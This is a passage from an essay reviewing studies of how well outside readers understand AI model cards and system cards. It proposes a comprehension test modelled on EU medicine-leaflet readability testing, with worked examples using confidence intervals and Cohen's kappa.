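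Asking readers to rate how understandable a card is would not reveal this mistake either, because a reader who made it thought the card was perfectly clear and would probably give it the highest rating.

### Analysts who read a language model's card

In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues checked whether readers understood a model card. They recruited 20 analysts who used machine learning or language-processing models at work, in industries such as finance, insurance and education. They excluded anyone with university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Each analyst thought aloud while reading the card of a real model on Hugging Face.

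The model was a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, further trained to do sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a piece of text is positive or negative. Almost half of the analysts could not correctly explain what the model did:

- four thought it classified text in some general way and could not say that its outputs were "positive" and "negative";
- two thought that the original DistilBERT did sentiment analysis as well;
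- one mistook the dataset used to train the model for the model itself;
- one would not attempt an answer.

Three others got it right but were unsure, and one of them called the answer a guess.

Some of these mistakes matter more than others. An analyst who is wrong about the original DistilBERT can still use the adapted version correctly, while one who mistakes the dataset for the model cannot use either. But these readers worked with such models and were only trying to find out what this one was for. Ten experts interviewed earlier had all doubted that non-experts would understand the card, yet the result was still worse than the researchers expected. The developers in Brazil predicted that their Model Card would be the clearer of their two documents, but a clearer document can still confuse many of its readers.

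The trouble arose partly because the information was spread over two cards, one for the original model and one for the adapted version. This is probably a common problem on Hugging Face, where many developers adapt each other's models.

The analysts then tried an interactive card that the researchers had built. It had a plain summary at the top, definitions, and warnings where a result was unreliable. Charts showed how well the model did on sentences mentioning race, gender and other sensitive characteristics. Readers could also type in their own sentences and disagree with the model's result. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use something like it in their daily work.

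Everyone saw the interactive card second, after a demonstration, when they had already spent time trying to understand the same model. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the new design. Many of the changes that analysts liked, such as the summary and the warnings, don't require interactivity, so developers could add them to an ordinary card with little effort. It would help to put the summary first, since one analyst admitted to losing patience after 30 or 40 seconds.

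### When readers miss the harm

The analysts in the study by Crisan and colleagues had more trouble with the information about harm than with the rest of the model card. One analyst took "bias" in a technical sense, to mean that a model fits its training data too closely, and thought it had nothing to do with discrimination. This was one person out of 20, but it is the most worrying result in the study, because it shows that an attentive reader could misunderstand a true warning.

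Another analyst agreed that unintended uses were important but asked how anyone could identify them. Only four of the 20 thought the interactive card's ethically difficult examples could start a discussion. Others found ethics and safety too abstract to bother with. Two analysts objected to more specific advice about ethics because they feared it would make people feel safer than they should.

The experts had also criticized the original card's short passage on ethics. It described the training data as "fairly neutral", and one expert wondered what that meant. Another complained that in statements like this, developers admit only that there is some bias somewhere.

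Boyd's 2020 dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, studies whether interventions help engineers who prepare training data find and address ethical problems. It defines ethical sensitivity as a tendency to notice, analyse and act on the parts of one's work that affect society. A document can help with one of these and not the others. In the dataset experiment that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, engineers with documentation were more likely to raise concerns, but they still struggled to plan a response.

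The analyst who misunderstood "bias" didn't notice the misunderstanding, while the one who asked about unintended uses knew something was unclear but couldn't work out what it meant, so they need different improvements. For the first, the developer could replace "bias" with a description of what happens, for instance that the legal chatbot more often tells tenants who write in dialect that they have no case. For the second, she could give examples of unsuitable uses and explain what goes wrong in each.

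### What lawyers and campaigners look for

Some readers understand the documents well enough to be dissatisfied with them. *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who inform AI policy and advocacy, 13 from civil society organisations and six legal experts. Sixteen worked in the United States. Each interviewee chose a type of document from a list that included Google's Model Cards, Microsoft's Transparency Notes and Meta's System Cards, then commented aloud on a completed example.

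The participants thought such documents worth having, but many wanted information that the documents did not cover. A lawyer reading a card for face recognition objected that it separated the model from its uses, where harm happens. Another participant said that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better" and worried that companies would reduce harm to a question of accuracy.

Meta's card for the Instagram feed gave an example of the rules the software uses to select posts. One researcher was pleased to see the example but suspected that Meta had picked a harmless one. With the full list, the researcher could have worked out which groups each rule might harm.

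Participants also asked about decisions that companies rarely publish. They wanted to know who had defined the problem, what the developers thought they were solving, how the company's incentives had affected the choice of metrics, and how much the people who labelled the data had earned. These details would help a campaigner argue that a company should not have built a product at all. An accurate error rate would be little help with that argument, because it only measures how often the product makes mistakes.

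Two readers can interpret the same words differently, as with the opening of one of Microsoft's Transparency Notes. The opening says the note will help readers understand how the technology works, the choices "system owners" can make, and the importance of considering the whole system. A participant from civil society took this as a warning that anyone who used the product was responsible for making smart choices, and would have preferred an account of the choices Microsoft had made and how those choices limited what users could do.

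Kawakami and colleagues describe these notes as written for end-users, but "system owners" sounds more like the companies that build on the technology. Those companies share the responsibility and can use advice about their own choices. To somebody defending the public, the same advice looks like an attempt to pass on the blame. The disagreement may therefore be more about whom Microsoft was addressing than about the sentence itself. Microsoft could make that clear by naming the intended reader in the first line.

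Another participant found an example in the same note too polite. Microsoft used the sentence "that was awesome", which can be sincere or sarcastic, to show that the software could misjudge tone. The participant suggested a swear word that is a compliment in one phrase and an insult in another. This example would look less professional, but it would give users a much better idea of how easily the software goes wrong.

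Several participants suspected that companies published documents for their most presentable models and kept quiet about the ones that most needed outside scrutiny. Some believed that companies used documentation to head off stricter regulation, or as an excuse to release powerful products quickly. One reader of a Transparency Note for sentiment analysis thought the listed limitations were so serious that Microsoft should not have been selling the product.

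These suspicions are plausible, but the interviews are evidence only of what the participants believed, not of why companies act as they do. All three researchers worked at Microsoft during the study, and some people they contacted refused on moral grounds to join research funded by a technology company. The 19 who agreed were therefore probably friendlier to the industry than their colleagues, which makes the amount of criticism more striking. The interviews took place in 2023, so they do not cover the system cards that companies publish now.

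Lawyers and campaigners mostly wanted more information, while the members of the public in the email study did better with less detail. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) see both missing information and too much detail in the cards that policymakers read. They offer a plain-language description of a model that would not be detailed enough for an AI researcher but would let a policymaker ask sensible follow-up questions. They also argue that missing safety details can affect policymakers more than a card's usual readers, and give missing information about where training data came from as an example.

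Complaints about jargon and missing information need separate remedies. An editor can rewrite a jargon-filled model card without running new tests, but rewriting won't add information the card lacks, such as where the training data came from.

### How well transparency serves end-users

In a survey of 400 people by Smith and colleagues, only 28% of the 250 end-users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the 94 people who build AI products and 49% of the 56 policymakers. The policymakers' figure is the least certain. Even in a random sample of that size, it could be off by 13 percentage points either way, and the researchers found most of the policymakers through their own contacts and further referrals.

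The 28% is not a verdict on model cards. The survey covered 13 kinds of transparency, including citations in a chatbot's answers, confidence levels, privacy policies and independent audits. For each one, respondents rated its importance and answered whether the AI tool they used provided it. The researchers then calculated a gap:

gap = average importance on a scale of 0 to 100 − percentage who said the tool provided it

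The end-users' gap for public documentation was 38 points. That number is hard to interpret by itself because it is an average rating minus a percentage of people. If everyone rated a feature 4 out of 5, which converts to 75 on a scale of 0 to 100, and 75% of them had it, the gap would be zero even though a quarter of them did not have it.

On average, end-users, builders and policymakers rated the 13 features almost equally important (82, 84 and 83), but they differed in how often they thought their tools provided them. End-users reported that their tools provided a feature only 47% of the time, compared with 65% for builders and 60% for policymakers.

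Some of the documentation that end-users thought was missing probably existed. The makers of the most popular chatbots publish system cards, but people who have never heard of them may say there is no documentation. Only 32% of end-users had used or heard of model cards, compared with 76% of builders and 70% of policymakers. The calculation excludes another 97 respondents who could not say whether their tool had documentation. Even end-users who knew about system cards rated them less useful than builders did, at 69 out of 100 compared with 80.

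Smith and colleagues also asked respondents to pick the three features they would find most useful in imaginary situations. For a low-stakes question, 12% of end-users picked a statement of what the system should and should not be used for, compared with 44% for a question about health. The option closest to a model card seems to have been "nutrition label", which only 6% of end-users picked for the health question, while 74% picked sources.

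Builders instead had to choose between AI models for a product, the sort of decision that model cards were meant to support. The share who picked at least one governance feature, such as audits, test results or information about training data, rose from 56% to 77%.

A tenant who asks a chatbot about her eviction is unlikely to look for the model's system card, however well the developer writes it. She would get more from a warning beside the answer that the chatbot sometimes gets deadlines wrong, with advice to ring the court. The card is still useful, because the firm that runs the chatbot can only write that warning if the model's developer has told it about the problem.

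End-users in a focus group wanted to know where their data went, how long companies kept it and who would be responsible for mistakes. Several thought current regulation was too weak to hold the companies to account. A warning beside an answer can't address these concerns, so even people who will never read a full system card have a reason to want someone else to read it.

### One record in two versions

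If readers need different amounts of detail, a publisher can offer two views of the same record, as *Evaluation Cards* does for test results. Its default view is a plain-language summary with three fixed notes for each test: what it measures, its main caveat and who it is for. Researchers can switch to a second view that shows the technical settings.

The cards' designers interviewed 12 people from their own networks, including engineers, evaluators and policy specialists. The policy specialists all stressed the need for clear conclusions, because policymakers have little time to piece together technical details. One of them said the cards would save a "huge" amount of time.

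However, translating the technical view into the summary can change the meaning. If a published score lacks the settings needed to repeat the test, the technical view lists the missing ones, while the summary states, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." For most tests, whether this statement appears depends on two settings that aren't part of the prompt, one for how random the model's answers are and one for how long they can be. A policymaker could reasonably conclude that nobody knows what questions the testers asked, when the questions may be public.

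The same warning also appears on almost every score. The designers applied their system to more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one of the required settings. The warning is a fair criticism of the industry, but because it is so common, it can't help a reader tell a reliable score from a doubtful one.

Warnings about conflicting results may be more useful because they are rarer. For instance, two organisations tested the language model Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark, and reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8%. Buyers who saw only one score would form very different impressions of the model depending on which one it was. A card that shows both scores gives even a non-technical reader a good reason to ask why they differ.

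*Evaluation Cards* leaves readers to decide whether a score is good enough for a particular purpose. This is reasonable, because the answer depends on the use and on local law. But that answer is the main thing the charity worker with the legal chatbot wants. She can learn from the summary what a test measured and who reported the result, but she has to judge for herself whether tenants will be safe.

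### Which studies tested comprehension

Most of this research measured something other than whether readers had understood the document.

| Study | Preference or opinion | Speed | Trust | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogucka and colleagues | Choice between card and report; usability rating | Time to read and write | Not measured | Indirectly, through the quality of emails |
| Bracamonte and colleagues | How understandable readers considered the cards | Not reported here | Perceived trustworthiness of the AI | Readers' own impression |
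| Crisan and colleagues | Comments on two cards | Not measured | Comments only | Whether analysts could explain what the model did |
| Kawakami and colleagues | Comments on one completed document each | Not measured | Suspicions about companies' motives | Not measured |
| Smith and colleagues | Satisfaction, importance and usefulness | Not measured | Whether people wanted to be able to trust AI | Not measured |
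| *Evaluation Cards* | Comments from interviews | One participant's impression | Not measured | Not measured |

Liang and colleagues added cards to 42 models and measured downloads, but people can download a model without understanding its card. Data on behaviour is therefore not always better evidence of understanding than readers' opinions.

Crisan and colleagues came closest to testing outsiders on a language model's own harm documentation. They had analysts read a real model card and compared what the analysts thought the model did with what it actually did, but they did not make the same comparison for harm. The misreading of "bias" came up in one analyst's comments, and the researchers did not check how many of the other 19 shared it.

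The study, published in June 2022 before ChatGPT, also used a card for a much simpler kind of model, one that sorted sentences into positive and negative. An analyst who misunderstood the card might have misread some customer reviews. The system cards of late 2026 are many times longer and cover models that can carry out cyberattacks or give medical advice. Readers may well understand these cards less, although today's readers have also had years of practice with chatbots.

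None of the six studies in the table tested whether outside readers understood a current chatbot's harm documentation as its authors meant it. Companies may have run such tests privately, as they do with other parts of their products.

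## How to test whether outsiders read a document as its authors meant it

In an outside interpretation study, researchers would give risk documentation to people who had no part in writing it, then test what those people take it to say and what they can do with it. Companies already have to show something similar for medicine leaflets in the EU. Before they can sell a new medicine, they must show the authorities that patients can find one warning among many in the leaflet, understand it and act on it. Readers of a system card face much the same problem, and like patients, they usually have nobody there to explain.

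IBM has a method for involving readers in AI documentation, but it mostly asks for their opinion.

### IBM's FactSheets and their readers

In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020), Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues drew on their experience of writing FactSheets for nearly two dozen models. They noticed that developers struggle to imagine what readers need to know, and often assume readers know far more than they do. They also concluded that no single form suits everyone.

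The method has seven steps. A team interviews the future readers, interviews the people who know the facts, drafts a template and tries to fill it in. The people who know the facts then fill it in properly, readers assess the result, and the team starts again for another audience.

In the sixth step, readers go through the finished FactSheet item by item as if they were using it for their own work. They point out anything missing, superfluous or confusing, and rank the information by importance. Each kind of reader does this separately, and their priorities may differ. For example, a developer choosing a program that recognises objects in photographs needs to know what input it accepts. A city's ethics board deciding whether residents should use the same program to report broken windows would worry more about whether a photograph can be traced to the person who took it.

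Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, studied a healthcare AI organisation that used the method for four models. They interviewed ten readers of the FactSheets for two of these models. The readers gave high marks for all seven qualities they rated, including ease of understanding. But when the researchers asked what was missing, three of the ten wanted help interpreting the models' test scores. One of them, a business analyst, asked, "What's a good range? What's a bad range?" Without knowing that, a reader can't use the scores to make a decision, even if the document seems clear.

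These three readers at least knew what they didn't understand. Nobody asked any of the ten to explain what a score meant, so the interviews could easily have missed a reader who confidently mistook a bad score for a good one. All ten also belonged to the organisation that had built the models, so they could ask a colleague, unlike a charity reading a public system card.

### What a medicine leaflet has to pass

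The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes a test for medicine leaflets that would catch many cases where readers are confident but wrong. An interviewer speaks individually with at least 20 people who can imagine needing the medicine. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can't take part, and the Commission recommends including people who find written information difficult. Companies may use other methods if they can justify them.

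The company decides in advance which messages matter most and writes down the correct answers. The interviewer then asks 12 to 15 questions aloud, in a different order and different words from the leaflet, so that participants can't answer by matching phrases. Participants find the relevant passage and explain it in their own words, while the interviewer notes where they get lost.

According to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Developing standards for labelling dispensed medicines* (2021), the industry standard for passing is that 90% of participants find the information and 90% of those show that they understand it. Since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the Commission sets the pass mark at 16 people out of 20.

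At least 16 of the 20 participants must answer each question correctly, so a leaflet fails if half of them misunderstand the warning about overdoses, even if everyone knows what the medicine is for. The 16 can be different people for each question. In a test with only five questions, the leaflet could therefore pass even if every participant got one wrong.

The UK guidance *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* also requires questions that describe a situation and test whether the participant knows what to do. For example, "You have taken these tablets for two days and your lips start to swell. What do you do?" might be a better question than "What are the side effects?"

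Twenty people are enough to expose a bad sentence but too few to measure how many patients understand it. The Wilson formula, a common choice for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p among n people:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.8, n is 20 and z is 1.96, so the interval is (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or roughly 58–92%. The true figure could be well below the 81% that the rule implies. A question that only 70% of patients could answer would still pass about one time in four. If 160 of 200 people answered correctly, the interval would narrow to 74–85%.

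The suggested procedure inflates the result slightly further. The company revises the leaflet and tests it on new people until a group of ten does well enough, then confirms the result with ten more. The first of those two groups may have done well partly by luck, so only the second gives an unbiased estimate. This is fine for improving a leaflet, which is the Commission's main reason for the test, but a researcher who wants to publish a comprehension rate should settle the text and the number of readers before testing.

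The company also chooses the key messages. The Commission forbids trivial questions that only serve to secure a pass, but the rule works only if somebody notices them. Passing also doesn't prove that people can use the information. In *Improving Patient Information* (2026), the MHRA, which regulates medicines in the UK, announced a project to find out what still stops people from using it, more than 20 years after these consultations became compulsory.

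A directive published on 3 December 2026 repeals the law behind the test, on which the Commission based its guideline, according to InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026). EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that most of the new rules will apply from December 2028.

The method also works for documents other than leaflets. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) used it on a summary of how the European Medicines Agency had decided to approve a medicine. Such a summary is more like a system card than a leaflet is, because it also has to explain a judgement about risk to people who did not make that judgement.

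### The study step by step

Suppose the company behind the legal chatbot publishes a card with a dozen harm entries, and researchers want to study whether outsiders read it as the company meant it. One entry is "In our tests, 5% of answers to questions in dialect gave the wrong deadline, compared with 1.2% in standard English."

1. Researchers from outside the company choose the entries to test, so that the company can't pick the easy ones.
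2. Each author of the card writes down, alone, what every chosen entry means: what goes wrong, for whom, how often, and what a reader should do about it. The authors then agree on one account. They finish before any reader sees the card, because otherwise they might adjust their meaning to fit the answers.
3. The researchers recruit at least 20 readers of each kind, for instance charity workers, downstream developers, regulators and tenants. Nobody who worked on the model or the card can take part.
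4. Each reader gets the whole card as published and a question such as "Does it matter how a tenant writes?" She has to find the entry that answers it.
5. She explains the entry in her own words. The interviewer follows up with what the Australian commission calls a probe question, which explores how far she understands the information or can apply it. "Five per cent of what?" would do.
6. She decides two realistic cases. In one, a tenant who writes in dialect wants to know when his appeal is due. In the other, the same tenant wants to know what "arrears" means. The warning bears only on the first, so a reader who distrusts the chatbot in both cases gets one of them wrong.
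7. Two people who did not write the card compare each reader's answers with the authors' account, without knowing what kind of reader gave them.

A few of the questions should be about topics the card doesn't cover. If the card doesn't mention criminal cases, the correct answer to a question about them is that the card doesn't cover them. A reader who concludes that the chatbot is safe for criminal cases has mistaken missing information for evidence of safety.

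The researchers also need a group that decides the same cases without the card. Most charity workers would probably tell any tenant to check a deadline with the court. If 14 out of 20 do so without the card and 16 out of 20 do so after reading it, the card has added very little.

Here is how one invented charity worker might do on the dialect entry.

| Part of the entry | Authors' account | Reader's account | Same? |
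|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The chatbot gives the wrong deadline for an appeal | It gets dates wrong | Roughly |
| For whom | Tenants who write in dialect, most of them native speakers | People who are still learning English | No |
| How often | 5 in 100 deadline questions asked in dialect | 5 in 100 answers on any subject | No |
| What to do | Check every deadline with the court | Send people with poor English to a solicitor | No |

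She might well call the entry perfectly clear. She would then send recent immigrants elsewhere and leave native speakers of the dialect alone with the chatbot, although the authors wanted to warn her about the native speakers. The authors could easily fix this by naming the dialects they tested and printing the advice about the court beside the figure. They should then try the new wording on new readers, since the old ones already know the answer.

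Software can't replace the readers in this test. A readability formula, which estimates difficulty from features such as word and sentence length, would rate the dialect entry as fairly easy. *Making leaflets clearer* treats such formulas as a rough guide and a face-to-face test with people as more rigorous.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Some comparisons use yes-or-no answers. Suppose an author and a reader each go through a list of 24 risks and mark the ones the card reports as present in the model.

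| | Reader: present | Reader: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author: present | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Author: absent | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 24 |

They agree on 16 of the 24 risks, or 67%. This sounds respectable, but two people who ticked boxes at random would also agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

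The expected agreement is what chance would produce if each person kept the same number of ticks. The author marks 15 risks as present and the reader marks 13, so by chance both would mark a given risk as present with probability 15/24 × 13/24 = 0.339. Both would mark it as absent with probability 9/24 × 11/24 = 0.172. The sum is 0.51, and

kappa = (0.667 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510) ≈ 0.32.

Agreement between the author and the reader is therefore about a third of the way from chance (0) to perfect (1). For comparison, two reviewers who sorted 730 recommendations for *Evaluation Cards* reached kappas between 0.865 and 0.895. They were researchers using agreed categories, so it would be unfair to expect a charity worker to match them.

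Kappa gives both kinds of disagreement equal weight, but a charity should not. The reader missed the warnings about the five risks that only the author marked, and somebody could get hurt as a result. The three risks that only the reader marked might make her avoid the chatbot for no reason.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every risk is present. If the author and the reader both marked 22 of the 24 risks and each marked a different one of the remaining two, they would agree 92% of the time, yet kappa would be about −0.04 because they would be expected to agree about that often by chance. Researchers should publish kappa for every reader, along with the four counts behind it (risks marked by both, only the author, only the reader, and neither), because an average can hide a few readers who understood almost nothing.

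Kappa also cannot replace the restatement. The charity worker in the earlier example would have ticked "worse performance for some groups" and agreed with the authors, while thinking of the wrong group.

### Obstacles

Researchers often can't show anyone the documents most worth testing. Silva and colleagues, for example, kept theirs confidential. A public system card avoids this problem, but its authors still have to explain what they meant, and they may refuse. Researchers could then still compare readers with one another. If 20 charity workers find four incompatible meanings in one sentence, some of them must have misunderstood it, whatever the authors intended.

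A company could instead run the study itself and hand the results to a regulator. Drug companies already do this with leaflets. Their applications must include the questions, the participants' responses, the interviewer's notes and every version of the leaflet that was tested.

Authors may also disagree among themselves, as the Brazilian developers did about the risks of their own models, and this limits how closely any reader can agree with them. Suppose two authors differ on 6 of 24 risks. Any answer the reader gives on each of those six contradicts one of them, so her average agreement with the pair can't exceed (18 + 3) / 24, or 87.5%. The remaining 12.5% should not be counted as misreading.

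Asking each author separately what a sentence in the model card means exposes disagreements early. It helps to ask about the sentence's meaning rather than the model's behavior, because two people can disagree about whether a model stereotypes tenants and still agree on what they wrote about it. If they disagree about what they wrote, they should rewrite the sentence before testing it on readers.

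Format is harder to deal with, because a reader who fails to find the dialect entry may have been hindered by the wording, the layout or the 39 pages before it. Showing her only the entry would remove the problem, but it would also make the test much less realistic. For leaflets, the European Commission requires a full mock-up in the real colours and on the real paper. For a system card, readers should get the actual file, with its search function and table of contents. To learn which feature caused the trouble, researchers can give half the readers, chosen at random, the same words in a different layout.

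Readers can also misunderstand the translation of a document that tested well in its original language. The Commission normally accepts a test in one language followed by a careful translation. That is risky for an entry about dialect, because the Portuguese word for "dialect" may suggest different speakers and a different social class. Entries like this should be tested in each language.

The most serious limitation is that readers can understand a false document perfectly. If the card gives the error rate as 0.5% when the company measured 5%, a reader who correctly reports 0.5% gets full marks, but relying on that figure could harm her tenants. The study measures how well readers understand the card, so someone with access to the company's internal record has to check whether the card is true. It makes sense to do that first, because making a false warning easier to understand would mislead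 more people.

### Two objections to testing readers

Some people would say that testing outsiders' understanding misses the point, because the documents are mainly valuable for making developers think. There is evidence that they do this. One member of the healthcare team told Piorkowski and colleagues that the template had raised questions "we may have thought about, but never documented in any way". If the developers fix the model as a result, tenants are safer even if none of them reads the card.

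This is a good argument against testing an internal record on outsiders, but a much weaker one against testing a published card, since a company that only wanted its staff to reflect could keep the document private. Thinking about readers also seems to prompt reflection. Another member of the team first skipped the interviews with readers to save time, and had to rewrite much of the FactSheet. New gaps in the document became obvious once this developer had a particular reader in mind. In five of the seven interviews with the team, developers said the method had helped them identify new documentation needs. Writing down what each harm entry means, as the study requires, would probably have a similar effect, because it is hard to explain "may be biased" to a researcher without deciding whom the bias might harm.

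The time that interviews take is a better reason to hesitate. Twenty interviews of 45 minutes take 15 hours, so covering four kinds of reader takes 60, not counting recruitment and scoring. A company that can write a 210-page system card can spare that time. A student who shares a small model on Hugging Face can't, and would do more good by spending it on testing the model. She could still show her model card to five strangers. If 30% of readers would misunderstand a sentence, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one of the five will.

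The other objection is that testing favors simple text, which may lead readers to trust a product more than they should. A friendly paragraph about safety is easier to understand than a table of error rates, and readers could answer every comprehension question correctly about a card that makes a poor chatbot sound harmless. The short card that Bracamonte and colleagues tested slightly lowered trust, so simple text doesn't always raise it, but one study of one card isn't enough to rule out the risk.

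Researchers can test this directly with two chatbots, one that gets deadlines wrong 0.1% of the time and one that gets them wrong 5% of the time. They write two cards for each chatbot, one in technical wording and one in plain wording. Each reader sees one card and decides whether to send tenants to that chatbot. The percentages below are invented and show two possible results for the plain wording.

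| Wording | Would use the chatbot with 0.1% errors | Would use the chatbot with 5% errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Plain, first possible result | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Plain, second possible result | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

Under the first result, plain wording raises readers' trust in the good chatbot and lowers it in the bad one, as a card should. Under the second, readers trust both chatbots more and can hardly tell them apart, so the objection holds for that card. The share of readers who would use a chatbot, averaged over the two, is 55% under the first result, the same as with technical wording, and 82.5% under the second. If researchers only asked readers how much they trusted the company, they could therefore easily choose the worse card.
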